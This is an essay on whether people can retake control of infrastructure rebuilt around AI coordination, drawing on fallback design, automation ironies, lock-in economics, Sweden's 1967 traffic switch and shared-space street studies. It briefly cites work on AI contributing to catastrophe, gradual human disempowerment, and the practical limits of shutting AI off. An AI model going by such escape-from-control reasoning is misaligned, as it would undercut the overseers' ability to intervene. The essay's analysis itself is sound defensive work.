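# Whether humans can take back control of infrastructure rebuilt around AI coordination

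## What taking control back would require

Roads, railways, ports and power grids all need coordination to settle matters such as which car crosses first, which train gets the track and which power station runs. People used to do most of this, with the help of signals, signs and rules that anyone could learn. In machine coordination, machines settle among themselves who does what and when, without a person deciding each case. It has spread for decades through ordinary automation and now also spreads through artificial intelligence (AI). Once engineers can count on it, they can redesign a place around it, and the redesign may remove what people would need to run the place themselves.

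When the power fails at an ordinary road junction, the traffic light goes dark. Under California's vehicle code, reproduced in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), every driver who arrives must then stop and may go on with caution when it is safe. If two vehicles enter from different roads at the same time, the one on the left normally gives way to the one on its right. Traffic is slow but keeps moving, because drivers know the rule and can follow it without electricity.

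The other junction has so far existed only in computer simulations. The computer scientists Dresner and Stone proposed it in 2008, and *Agreement Technologies for Coordination in Smart Cities* (2024) develops it for a future in which every vehicle drives itself and can communicate with the road. An approaching vehicle sends a message with its size, speed, arrival time and intended turn. A program called the intersection manager simulates the vehicle's path and checks it against confirmed reservations. If the paths conflict, the vehicle must send another request later. The junction needs no lights, and a human driver would have no way to request a slot. The design includes no rule for people to follow if the manager fails. They could improvise, but only if the vehicles still had steering wheels and someone aboard who could drive.

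### Using AI, removing people, rebuilding the place

The phrase "dependence on AI" covers three situations that differ a great deal in how easily anyone can get out of them.

An organisation may use AI for a task without depending on it. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026), a paper about British financial firms, gives the example of a firm that uses a customer-service assistant built on a language model but still has enough contact-centre staff to take the calls if the assistant fails.

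Or the organisation may remove the human way of doing the task. Suppose the assistant works well and the firm shrinks its contact centre to save money. The software is the same and customers notice nothing, but the firm can no longer do without the assistant. Shelby identifies the temptation to make such cuts as the real risk in the example, because the change happens silently. Switching the software off does not undo the change. *AI Debris* (2026) uses the term "capability debris" for what remains after an organisation withdraws an AI system: too few skilled staff, lost know-how that nobody wrote down, and less confidence in human judgement.

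Redesigning the surroundings goes further, because the human way of doing things no longer fits afterwards. The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls this "enveloping". In robotics, an envelope is the space a robot can reach, and a dishwasher is in effect a small envelope, a box built around what a simple machine can do. Floridi (2011) argued in *Children of the Fourth Revolution* that engineers were doing the same to the wider world, and that driverless vehicles were working better because their surroundings suited them better. His low opinion of machine intelligence is now dated, but his worry about the surroundings still applies: people may have to adjust to a place built for machines because that is "sometimes the only, way to make things work".

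This is the hardest of the three to undo, because somebody has to rebuild the place as well as retrain the people. A firm that has lost its contact centre can slowly hire and train new staff, and the desks and telephones will still suit them. New staff in a redesigned place, such as a junction with no signals or a container yard laid out for driverless vehicles, may find nothing they can use. Other firms and users will also have fitted their own equipment to the new arrangement by then, so the owner may be unable to go back alone, a problem economists call lock-in.

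A cyberattack on the Danish shipping company Maersk in June 2017 gives a rough illustration, though it involved ordinary automation rather than AI. Malicious software knocked out computers across the company. At its terminal in Tacoma, Washington, unloading slowed severely for two days, but the dockworkers "did everything on paper", a union official told Fortune (2017). Three days after the attack, one of Maersk's two Rotterdam terminals was accepting export goods by truck, while the other, which was fully automated, remained closed, according to NL Times' *Ransomware-hit Rotterdam port terminal reopens; Few Dutch businesses claim damages* (2017). The automated terminal was the company's flagship and the model for its other terminals, as DutchNews' *Smart port in Rotterdam confounded by cyber attack* (2017) noted. Import deliveries there were expected to resume six days after the attack,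 according to a later Fortune story (2017).

Three terminals are weak evidence, because the attack may have damaged their computers unequally and the older Rotterdam terminal was barely working either. Tacoma did have a crew on the quay who could work from paper.

### The right to stop and the ability to stop

Formal reversibility is the legal right and technical ability to switch a system off. Practical reversibility is the ability to switch it off and still deliver the service without unacceptable expense or disruption. The junction for driverless vehicles could have full formal reversibility, since its owner can always cut the power, but no practical reversibility.

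*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) disputes the common idea that people can always turn a dangerous computer off, mainly by arguing that an organisation may keep legal authority over a system and physical access to it, yet be unable to intervene because it has no workable alternative. Most of the paper examines how AI might contribute to catastrophes far larger than a stalled port, but this argument applies at any scale. Sienicki and Sienicki would ask whether delegation "remains reversible in practice".

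Sienicki and Sienicki break the capacity to intervene into six factors. People must be able to locate the process, observe what it is doing, and isolate or interrupt its parts, and somebody must have effective authority to do so. The other two factors are how much important functions depend on the system and how much independent fallback capacity exists. An off switch helps with isolation but doesn't reduce dependence or provide fallback capacity. Sienicki and Sienicki say the factors are a checklist, not a measurement, and they offer no formula for combining them. They also warn that a second copy of the same system isn't fully independent. It may keep a service running through a hardware fault, but it doesn't help if the fault is in the system's own behaviour.

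Either kind of reversibility can exist without the other. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on control over AI, gives the example of a hospital whose oversight committee can order an AI system suspended, although the hospital has no safe way to carry on without it. It also describes the opposite case, in which switching systems would be technically straightforward but no responsible body has to consider a well-founded complaint.

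Lawmakers have so far dealt mainly with the formal power to stop AI systems, and not very thoroughly. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) surveyed forty instruments for governing AI in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to bring a high-risk system to a halt in a safe state, using a "stop" button or something similar. Perez found no AI instrument that requires anyone to remain able to deliver a service without AI. The American continuity rules he checked, for health data, electricity and banking, do not require it either. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, comes nearest, listing a move to a backup system or an earlier version among the measures the government should consider requiring.

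Perez would go further and require hospitals, banks and utilities to sustain essential services through an interruption. They would have to maintain only a defined minimum, enough to sort patients by urgency, authorise payments or keep water flowing. Engineers would call this a degraded mode, a planned way of running a service when part of its normal system is missing.

### Five needs of a working fallback

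A fallback keeps a service going, perhaps at lower capacity, when its normal system fails or somebody switches it off. Many organisations have a written fallback plan. Shelby argues that a fallback which is "documented but not resourced is not a control", and that if the manual process has deteriorated, the fallback is "fictional", whatever the firm's risk register records. A working fallback needs five things.

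1. Information that people can read. It has to be human-legible, meaning that people can read, understand and act on it without help from the system they are replacing. A screen that goes blank along with the computer does not count.
2. Physical controls. There must be something to turn, pull or press that works while the system is off. For equipment under the control of an AI agent, Perez proposes a clearly marked manual control that anyone present can use to start a safe stop, without a password or technical knowledge.
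3. Enough trained staff. Both words matter, since three experts cannot do the work of a department and a full department that has forgotten the procedure is not much better.
4. Authority to act. The people on the spot need a law, a standing order or a superior they can reach, so that they do not lose the first hour finding out whether they are allowed to begin.
5. Time. The service has to tolerate the delay while people work out what has happened and take over.

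A junction with a dark traffic light meets all five requirements with almost no extra effort. Drivers can see one another, they have brakes and steering wheels, they have passed a driving test, they are following the vehicle code when they proceed, and stopping first gives them time to look. The junction for driverless vehicles might meet none of these requirements.

Meeting only some of the five requirements is not enough, as an accident that Perez recounts shows. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. The escalator had a marked stop button that anyone was free to press. Riders passed for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the machine, and the man died ten days later. The riders had a control and the authority to use it, but none of them both knew what to do and did it.

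These five needs are the test for the cases that follow, from streets and railways to hospitals and elections. Most of those cases involve ordinary automation, so how far each one applies to advanced AI has to be judged separately.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Trained staff are probably the easiest of the five to lose without noticing. The classic account of why is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about chemical plants, power stations and cockpits. A designer who thinks human operators are unreliable will automate whatever can be automated. Bainbridge pointed out that this leaves operators with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. In practice, they watch the machine and take over when it fails.

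People cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Nor can they check a computer's decisions in real time if it was installed because it decides faster and weighs more factors than they can. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for its effects until they are beyond control.

An expert who takes control after years of watching a screen may have become a novice, because physical skill fades without use. Experienced operators adjust a process with a few well-judged moves and the output settles smoothly at its new level, while novices repeatedly overshoot and correct. Knowledge of the process fades too, because people easily retrieve only what they use often. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing at the moment they take over. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in a quarter to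 half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the plant. Someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time, even though the plant is behaving strangely and controlling it takes more skill than usual.

Bainbridge observed that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. A fallback's success in a plant's third year, while the old crew still works there, is therefore little evidence that it will succeed in the twentieth.

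In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge recommended letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift or, where that is impossible, giving them simulators. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so training has to teach general strategies as well as set responses. She held that only a reliable automatic response can handle failures that unfold within seconds, and that engineers should not build the process if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Her "final irony" was that the most successful automated systems, which hardly ever need a person, may need the greatest investment in training.

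Bainbridge reasoned from other people's studies and did not estimate how fast skill decays in a working plant. But her argument applies to any kind of machine, provided that operators stop practicing and rarely have to take over, and a more capable AI makes both more likely.

*The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which what people gain from practice is multiplied by the skill they still have, so a group with almost none left recovers almost nothing. In one of the model's settings, reserving a fifth of tasks for people working without AI preserved 92% more capability than the baseline. The paper acknowledges that evidence supports the decay rates it assumes but not the tipping points it predicts. The multiplication also seems too harsh to me as a general law, since apprentices start from nothing every year, although they do need someone left to teach them.

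### What the fallback is worth

Machine coordination can still be the right choice. *Legal and ethical implications of applications based on agreement technologies* (2024) describes simulations in which a junction for driverless vehicles cut delays drastically compared with traffic lights, provided that traffic was balanced and every vehicle was autonomous. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate's *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, guidance for operators of critical infrastructure, accepts that AI can cut costs and improve decisions, but warns that models can become less accurate as conditions change and that safety steps can be bypassed. Sienicki and Sienicki add that AI can help essential services detect and respond to disruption. If a machine prevents more harm in normal operation than its rare failures cause, insisting on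 human control could lead to more deaths.

Fallbacks also cost money every year, even when unused. *Who Can Change Course?* grants that keeping experienced staff and backup arrangements may reduce efficiency in the short term, and that an organisation cannot remove every dependency. Shelby therefore proposes giving little attention to low-stakes tools with easy substitutes and concentrating on critical services that would fail along with their AI. Those services need a plan for leaving and, if possible, some engineering to make leaving easier.

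Taking control back would require deciding which services need a fallback that people can run, how much of the normal service it must deliver, and who pays to maintain it. Sienicki and Sienicki also raise a larger worry, gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose their influence over society as a whole. The decisions that affect it tend to be small and local, such as whether to renew a simulator contract or replace the last person on the night shift who has run the plant by hand.

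## Lock-in theory and the cost of going back

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, by the economist W. Brian Arthur (1983), introduces increasing returns, the property that a system becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Its example is an island where cars arrive all at once and nobody has decided which side of the road to use. Drivers choose for themselves at first, but once one side gets clearly ahead, everyone else joins it because driving against the majority is dangerous. The winning side need not be the better one, and a dog running into the road on the first morning might determine which side wins. After that, a small reward for individual drivers who changed sides would probably achieve nothing.

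The drivers are then locked in, because each would lose too much by changing sides, even if the other side would serve them all better. A port or road network whose vehicles all deal with the same kind of program could become locked in the same way. A small change to Arthur's model lets us work out whether its users could go back, which depends partly on how many would do so together.

### How chance can settle the outcome

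Arthur replaced the island with two technologies, A and B, and a long line of buyers who arrive one at a time, in random order, to replace a worn-out machine. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Four leading journals rejected the paper before a version appeared in 1989, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Increasing Returns*. In *Path Dependence*, the economic historian Douglas Puffert illustrates the model with numbers. A buyer who prefers A gets a value of 10 from A and 8 from B when nobody else has either. The values are reversed for a buyer who prefers B. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value for the next buyer.

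The first buyers take their favourites, so A's lead over B rises or falls by one at random with each arrival. Suppose that by chance A moves 20 ahead. Its bonus is now 2 points larger than B's, which exactly cancels the preference of buyers who favour B. At a lead of 21, they buy A as well. From then on every sale goes to A and makes it more attractive still, although half the people arriving would have chosen B on equal terms.

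If the two technologies start level, each has an even chance of winning, and on average about 440 buyers arrive before either gets 21 ahead. But early luck matters a lot, because a lead of only 10 gives A about a 74% chance of winning.

Some technologies share the market with their rivals instead of locking in. Hydroelectric power, for example, becomes more expensive as the good dam sites run out, so later buyers choose something else. Arthur noted that rivals can also coexist if the benefit of extra adopters levels off. At driverless junctions, that benefit might not level off until very late in adoption, because the simulations that showed drastic cuts in delays assumed that every vehicle was autonomous. A few remaining human drivers could undo much of the gain, which would give everyone else a reason to want them excluded.

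### Going back alone and going back together

Arthur's buyers never go back. Each keeps the machine, and its value stays as it was on the day of purchase. A model of reversal needs two changes: the bonus has to depend on how many people use the system now, and leaving has to carry a switching cost, which is what it takes to move from one system to another in equipment, training and lost service. A user of a machine system then gains by returning to the human one only if

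h + r·n(h) − c > m + r·n(m)

Here h and m are the values of the human and machine systems on their own, r is the value that each other user adds, n(h) and n(m) are the numbers of users on each system, and c is the switching cost.

Suppose the human system by itself is worth h = 10 to each user and the machine system m = 8. Each person on a system adds r = 0.1 to its value for everyone on it, and switching subtracts c = 1. All 100 users are on the machine system, so staying is worth 8 + 10 = 18 to each of them. Someone who goes back alone gets 10 from the human system and almost nothing from its user base, and loses 1 by switching, which leaves about 9. If all 100 go back together, each gets 10 + 10 − 1 = 19.

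| Users who go back | Value to each who goes back | Value to each who stays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 17.9 |
| 46 | 13.6 | 13.4 |
| 91 | 18.1 | 8.9 |
| 100 | 19.0 | (nobody stays) |

Everyone in this example would be better off if they all switched to the human system, but nobody is making a mistake by staying on the current one. Appealing to individuals won't work, because the first person to switch loses half the value of the service. A binding date for everyone to switch together would solve this.

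The middle rows show why a gradual return is unpleasant. Once 46 people have moved back, moving is better than staying, so the rest have reason to follow. But those 46 now get 13.6 each, down from 18 before anyone moved, and they don't get more than 18 until about 90 people have moved. A government that lets people return gradually has to get them through a long period in which both systems work badly.

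Arthur warned that subsidies in such markets put policy on a "razor-edge", since small ones fail to revive the excluded technology and large ones drive out the dominant one. With these numbers, offering 8 to anyone who returns persuades nobody, but offering 9 persuades the first user and then all the others, because each departure makes the next one easier. If everybody collected the subsidy, it would cost 900 and produce a total gain of 100. An enforceable common date could get everyone to return without the payments.

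Even if everyone moves together, going back is worthwhile only if h − m > c, because the bonuses cancel. In the example, the human system is better by 2 and the switching cost is 1, so the condition holds. If the switching cost rose to 2.5, or if people lost so much skill that the human system was worth only 8.5 to them, a coordinated return would leave them worse off. And if the machine system was better to begin with, as it often will be, people who stay with it are getting what they prefer.

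When the machine system breaks down, its value falls to roughly zero, and increasing returns no longer keep anyone in it. Recovery then depends on whether the human system still works and how quickly people can get it going. The inequality therefore matters mainly for a planned withdrawal from a system that is still running, perhaps because it has become unsafe or too expensive. In an emergency, the five needs of a working fallback matter more.

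### The quarrel over the typewriter

The most famous supposed case of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. The economic historian Paul David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traced it to Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. The machine's metal typebars jammed when struck in quick succession, and during six years of improving it Sholes rearranged the keys to reduce the jams. The arms maker Remington took on its manufacture in 1873. At the start of the 1880s there were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and rivals with different mechanisms soon offered more sensible layouts. One had a home row of ten letters that could spell over 70% of English words.

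David thought that touch typing decided the contest between keyboard layouts. People learned it on Remington's QWERTY layout from its beginnings in the late 1880s. Offices bought QWERTY machines because they could find typists for them, and new typists learned QWERTY because offices had the machines. By the 1890s a manufacturer could change its keyboard cheaply, but a trained typist could not easily change habits, so rival makers offered QWERTY too. By this reasoning, AI coordination could be harder to leave than QWERTY, because both the equipment and the people might be expensive to change back.

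David's claim that the world had settled on the wrong keyboard relied on US Navy experiments from the 1940s, which suggested that retraining typists on August Dvorak's layout would pay for itself within ten days of full-time work. In *The Fable of the Keys*, the economists Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) reviewed the typing experiments and found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was inferior to Dvorak's design. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, add that Lieutenant Commander Dvorak himself conducted the Navy study, and that a government test of 20 typists in 1956 found no case for switching. They also defend the original design, noting that letters with neighbouring typebars on Sholes's machine follow one another only 146 times in a 145,000-word book by Mark Twain, compared with 2,358 times if the same machine had used Dvorak's layout.

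Galbraith and Kay emphasize that QWERTY still dominates even though anyone can now rearrange a computer keyboard with software. Software removes the cost of new equipment, but people would still have to relearn how to type, so QWERTY's dominance doesn't settle whether habit or merit keeps it in place. Puffert cites an estimate by the ergonomics expert Donald Norman that QWERTY is about 10% less efficient than its alternatives, but accepts that switching would not be worthwhile. This is a notable concession from someone who was David's research assistant on the 1985 paper.

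The broader objection concerns what "locked in" should mean. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, separated three degrees of path dependence, the general term for outcomes that depend on earlier events:

- First degree: an early choice constrains people later but does no harm. They may have picked one of two equally good standards.
- Second degree: people come to regret the choice, but nobody could have known better when they made it.
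- Third degree: people knew of a better outcome and could feasibly have reached it, then or later, but they failed to.

Liebowitz and Margolis held that only an avoidable, third-degree error counts as a market failure. They doubted that such errors are common, because anyone who sees a better option can profit by organising the move to it. A landowner can offer low rents to the first firms in a promising district and recover the money from later arrivals, and a patent owner can do much the same with early customers.

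This is a good reply where somebody owns the better option, but a weaker one for human fallbacks. Nobody owns drivers' knowledge of what to do when a traffic light is out, so no company would profit from paying people to maintain it. If a return to human control needs a sponsor, the sponsor will usually have to be a public authority or an organisation that bears the losses when its own machines fail.

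Britain's coal wagons are better evidence for lock-in than the keyboard. British railways hauled coal in small, antiquated wagons until the middle of the twentieth century. Puffert reports Scott's finding that modern wagons, owned and controlled by the railways, would have cut operating costs by about 56%. The historian Van Vleck has defended the small wagons as convenient for small deliveries, but Scott found few customers who benefited. Collieries and other firms owned many of the wagons, and regulations obliged the railways to carry them at set rates or compensate the owners. The railways would also have saved little until a large share of the old wagons had gone, the same problem that a lone returner faces. The small wagons disappeared only after the state had nationalised both the railways and the mines.

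The critics won the argument about typewriters, or at least showed that nobody has much to gain by changing. Their criticism doesn't refute the difficulty of getting everyone to switch together, and the coal wagons suggest that doing so can be expensive. The cost depends on who owns the equipment and which rules apply, and Arthur's model includes neither.

### What changes while people wait

The inequality also holds h and c fixed, but both are likely to get worse after a switch to machine coordination. As Bainbridge described, skills fade, which lowers the value of the human system and adds retraining to the cost of restoring it. Owners sell or scrap the old equipment, and its makers close or turn to other products.

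Lock-in is worse when equipment has to fit together. Railway track and wheels wear out at different times, so a railway that replaces one has to match the other. Puffert points out that a gauge can therefore stay in use longer than any piece of equipment built to it. Spain's broad gauge has become more of a nuisance as the country's trade with the rest of Europe has grown, but Spain has kept it because converting would cost an estimated $5 billion.

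The historian Thomas Hughes, who studied the growth of electric power networks between 1880 and 1930, used "momentum" for a broader form of lock-in. A young system is easy to shape. As it grows, it acquires engineers with careers in it, factories that supply it, investors, university courses and regulations. The people and organisations involved then have reasons to keep it going in the same direction. Hughes thought a mature system could still be changed, but that it would take far more force.

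David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that society can easily change a technology while it is new, but does not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that are cheap to correct, since nobody can reliably foresee which ones will need correcting. In terms of the inequality, that means attending to h and c from the beginning, when doing so may seem a waste of money.

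Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, applies similar reasoning to AI. In Herrera's framework, AI becomes infrastructure when others organise their work around it, when people need access to it to take part, and when replacing it would cause serious disruption. Herrera does not test this conceptual framework against data, but a regulator could look for the first condition early, before AI becomes difficult to replace.

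### Sweden changes sides

In September 1967 Sweden moved all its traffic from the left side of the road to the right, the kind of change that small inducements could not bring about on Arthur's island. The switch involved no machine coordination, and it was to a new convention rather than back to an old one. But increasing returns are rarely stronger than in this case, because a driver who changes sides alone may die. Sweden's switch shows that increasing returns are not enough to make a system irreversible.

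David M. Baldwin described the operation for American road engineers a few months later in *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving*. In a 1955 referendum, 83% of Swedish voters had chosen to keep driving on the left. Parliament nevertheless approved the change in May 1963, by almost six to one, mainly because cross-border traffic was growing fast and Sweden's neighbours drove on the right.

The delay had been expensive. Official estimates put the cost of changing at 16 million kronor in 1943, 27 million in 1946 and 215 million in 1959. By 1967 it was over 600 million, or about $120 million. Inflation can explain only part of the rise. Sweden had also acquired far more cars, and more roads and buses built for driving on the left, as Collingridge would have expected. Still, the final bill was only about 5% of the country's annual spending on motor transport. A special vehicle tax covered nearly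 all of the bill.

A six-member commission with its own staff ran the preparations for the rest of the four years. Slightly more than half of the money went on vehicles, especially buses, whose doors were on the wrong side. Some 2,900 buses got new doors, another 630 were completely rebuilt, and operators bought about 4,000 new ones. More than half of the new buses replaced ones that were due to retire anyway. Road authorities altered about 800 traffic signals and put up or replaced an estimated 220,000 signs, many of which they covered until the day of the change. They painted the new road markings in white next to the old yellow ones and told drivers to follow the yellow markings until that day and the white ones afterwards.

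So the left-hand system ran almost normally until the last few hours. Early on Sunday, September 3, the authorities stopped ordinary traffic for five hours in most of the country and for up to 28 hours in Stockholm. Traffic began moving on the right at five in the morning, under lower speed limits. In the first days, nearly 150,000 volunteers stood at busy crossings to remind pedestrians of the new rules.

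In the first two months, fatal accidents were well below the usual rate for the season and total accidents were about average. Bicycle and moped injuries were more common than normal in the first few weeks. Baldwin thought it too early to tell the full story, and two months is too short to judge the long-term effect on safety. Lower speed limits, new traffic rules and a rebuilt street plan in Stockholm also make it hard to tell how much the change of side affected the figures. But they are good evidence that the transition caused no disaster.

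Old habits still persisted. The average driver slipped back to the left at least once, and about twice as many pedestrians as before looked the wrong way first. One Swedish psychologist expected such reflexes to last until 2020. Public opinion adapted faster, with 57% in favour of the change and 20% against nearly two months after it.

### What Sweden had that an AI-coordinated system might lack

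Sweden's drivers were in practice, and on September 3 they needed the same skills with left and right exchanged. Most of their cars already had the steering wheel on the left, which suited driving on the right. Volunteers at crossings could remind pedestrians which way to look. People returning from machine coordination might need more than reminders, because they might have to recover a skill they had not used for ten years or learn one they had never had.

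Sweden could also stop traffic in most of the country for five hours on a Sunday morning. A power grid or an intensive care ward has to keep running throughout the change, so people would have to take it over in stages, and the inequality gives its worst results for partial returns.

The human system may also have too little capacity for everyone to return. A junction run by software may handle far more traffic than people could manage with signals. If a city has grown to rely on the extra traffic, some users would have to give up journeys, or wait much longer, before the others could go back. The calculation of a joint return leaves this problem out because it assumes that all 100 users can move to the human system without crowding it. That assumption fits a change in which side of the road people drive on, since a road carries about as many cars on the right as on the left.

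Practice beforehand was a problem even for Sweden. In simulator tests, drivers who switched from left to right and back to left made more mistakes than drivers who had never switched, so the planners decided not to train people in right-hand driving before the changeover. Bainbridge's case for regular manual practice can still hold, because manual control of a plant need not contradict what operators do the rest of the time. But the Swedish tests suggest that designers should make a fallback resemble everyday practice where they can, because rehearsing one that requires the opposite reflexes could itself cause accidents.

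Finally, Sweden had a parliament that could bind all two million of the country's motorists to one date, and more than four years to prepare. Some AI-coordinated systems would be better placed. The owner of a single container terminal could order a return to human control on its own authority, if it had kept the means to carry one out. A logistics network shared by hundreds of firms in a dozen countries has no single owner who could give that order. Each firm might have the legal right to leave, but it would still face the choice between 9 and 18.

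## Shared-space streets: taking out signals and kerbs, and putting them back

A council that regrets a street's design has an easier problem than Sweden had in 1967, when the whole country switched to driving on the right. The council owns the street and can rebuild it without asking millions of people to change their habits on the same morning. Over the past three decades, councils in several European countries have removed signals and kerbs from streets, and some have put a few of them back. Each scheme rebuilt a place around a new way for people to coordinate. Rebuilding of this kind is also what makes machine coordination hardest to undo, although none of these schemes used AI or any other automation.

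Shared space is a street design that removes kerbs, signs, signals or markings so that users negotiate by sight. The idea came from Hans Monderman (1945–2008), a traffic engineer who worked on road safety in the Dutch province of Friesland. Monderman believed that the more rules a road imposes, the less responsible its users feel for one another. Removing the instructions deliberately leaves drivers unsure who has priority, so they slow down, look at the people around them and work it out. *Sinn und Unsinn von Shared Space* ("Sense and Nonsense of Shared Space"), a German assessment by Gerlach, Methorst and colleagues, repeats an example from the European project that developed the idea, which is that a school with children playing outside slows drivers far more than a sign warning of children when none are in sight.

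Negotiating by sight only works at low speed. A table that Gerlach and colleagues reproduce from the project's literature links frequent eye contact to speeds below 30 km/h. Eye contact is limited at speeds up to about 60 km/h, and in faster traffic people rely on rules and signals. Monderman did not want to convert every road. He thought drivers would accept low speeds only over short distances and, according to Project for Public Spaces' *Where the Sidewalk Doesn't End*, used to say that "the slow network needs the fast network to work". Shared space was meant to exist alongside ordinary, well-regulated main roads that could take the through traffic.

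### Drachten's roundabout

The showpiece is the Laweiplein, a junction in the Frisian town of Drachten that had traffic lights until about 2000. Monderman's scheme replaced them with a square, fountains and a roundabout. Gerlach and colleagues say the roundabout has almost no signs except those in the middle that mark it as a roundabout. They put motor traffic at about 18,000 vehicles a day. Some 5,000 cyclists a day can either join the cars or ride across the square in any direction. Pedestrians have crossings on all four approaches, about 30 metres back from the roundabout.

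The NHL, a Dutch university of applied sciences, evaluated the junction in 2007 using traffic counts, video and questionnaires from before and after the change. *Shared space*, Moody and Melia's critical review of the research, summarises the results and gives a higher traffic figure of about 22,000 vehicles a day. Accidents fell, as did delays for both vehicles and pedestrians. Drivers and cyclists felt slightly less safe, as Monderman's theory would predict. Most pedestrians still preferred the crossings to the open square, and some hurried when crossing. Pedestrians made up only 9.7% of the people questioned before the change and 13% afterwards, so the evaluation is weak evidence about them.

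Moody and Melia also cite an objection by Gerlach's team that replacing a crossroads with a roundabout normally reduces speeds, and therefore serious accidents, even if the kerbs and signs stay. A roundabout also has a priority rule that drivers already know. The Laweiplein is good evidence that a busy junction can run without traffic lights, but isolating the effect of removing kerbs and signs would require comparing it with an ordinary roundabout carrying similar traffic.

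Other schemes have also had good results. At Skvallertorget, a square in the Swedish city of Norrköping, most pedestrians who met a vehicle kept the same speed and direction, and most drivers who did not react to a pedestrian were already going slower than 30 km/h. But Kaparias, Bell and colleagues (2015) point out in *Behavioural analysis of interactions between pedestrians and vehicles in street designs* that nobody had studied behaviour there before the change. Poynton, a small town in Cheshire, rebuilt a signalled crossroads that carried 26,000 vehicles a day. The junction had one minor injury accident in the next three years, compared with four to seven serious incidents a year in the three years before.

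Moody and Melia note that the Dutch towns with the first shared-space schemes also had many separate routes for pedestrians and cyclists. British enthusiasts left out this separation and promised more benefits, including better health and a shift from driving to walking and cycling.

### What pedestrians did in Ashford

Ashford, in Kent, opened its scheme in 2008 on part of a former one-way ring road. At its centre, Elwick Square, the council replaced signals, guardrails, kerbs and road markings with a level surface of granite blocks and a 20 mph limit. Around 11,000 vehicles a day still drove through. Early reviews were very positive. Members of a study group from the urban design service RUDI (2010) tested drivers by walking backwards into the traffic, and concluded that eye contact wasn't necessary. The local police commander told them that the only collision so far was a car hitting a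 lamp-post.

Moody and Melia went to the square in early 2011 with video cameras and a questionnaire. Before filming, they divided it into zones, so that they could not fit the boundaries to what they saw. They recorded 281 pedestrian movements, of which 179 involved crossing the traffic area or one of the "courtesy crossings", informal crossing places at the edges of the square. They found that:

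- 56% of the people crossing went round the edge of the square;
- 17% of them ran;
- when a pedestrian's path conflicted with a vehicle's, the pedestrian gave way first 72% of the time;
- even at the courtesy crossings, drivers gave way first in only 37% of conflicts.

They also interviewed 144 people, stopping every fifth passer-by, and 72% said they sometimes worried about sharing the square with traffic (91% of the women and 58% of the men). Among the 124 who compared the square with its old layout, 80% had felt safer before, though that comparison relies on memories of a road that had been gone for more than two years. Unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain the complaints, since 83% of daily users wanted changes, compared with 56% of people who came less than once a week.

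Government research had given a much more favourable account of the same square. The Department for Transport had hired MVA Consultancy to study ten British sites, and MVA reported that all 30 pedestrians it tracked in Elwick Square followed a "desire line", the route a person would naturally choose. But MVA drew the desire lines after watching where people walked. If people detour to avoid cars and the researcher then draws the line along the detour, everyone will appear to be walking freely.

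MVA also found slower traffic at sites with more shared-space features, and the department's guidance treated this as an effect of the design. Moody and Melia objected that engineers may have been more willing to remove kerbs where traffic was already slow. MVA's analysis left out measures that slow traffic on their own, such as narrowing the road.

The amount of traffic probably explains much of why people were happy with some of these streets and not others. Britain's Transport Research Laboratory found that adults were willing to mingle with vehicles at flows below about 90 an hour, but treated the space as a conventional road by 110 an hour. Elwick Square had between 723 and 863 vehicles an hour during the interviews. Fewer than 1,000 vehicles a day cross the market square in the German town of Bocholt. Gerlach and colleagues report that vehicles have legal priority there, but pedestrians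 tend to take it, settling each case with the driver.

Ashford's low number of collisions is consistent with all of this. A street can have few accidents because it frightens people, since those who wait, run or take the long way round are seldom hit. Moody and Melia also wondered whether accidents would rise if shared space became common and the unease wore off.

### Exhibition Road on film

The shared-space scheme on London's Exhibition Road, an 800-metre street lined with museums, cost about £29 million. The street previously had a 16-metre carriageway between two 4-metre pavements. The council removed the kerbs, put everything on one level, and gave traffic an 8-metre strip on the eastern side. The other half of the old carriageway became a "transition zone" for pedestrians, cycles, parking and coaches. The council also closed Thurloe Street, at the southern end, to through traffic.

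Kaparias and colleagues compared video from August 2008 with video from the last three months of 2011, analysing five hours from each period at each of three places. They recorded how pedestrians and drivers reacted when they met. On the main stretch, by the museum entrances, their counts give these results:

| Main stretch of Exhibition Road | 2008 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles per hour | 911 | 472 |
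| Pedestrians crossing per hour | 214 | 334 |
| Encounters with steadily moving vehicles | 241 | 196 |
| Pedestrian kept the same pace | 43% | 27% |
| Pedestrian stopped to let the vehicle pass | 32% | 56% |
| Driver slowed down or stopped | 14% | 7% |

Monderman's theory predicts the opposite of the last two rows, which also surprised Kaparias and colleagues. They suggested that with fewer cars, people found it easier to wait a few seconds for a single vehicle to pass than to push across in front of it. Pedestrians can therefore give way out of convenience as much as fear. In 2011, 73 of 75 pedestrians carried on without changing pace when the traffic was stationary or slower than walking speed.

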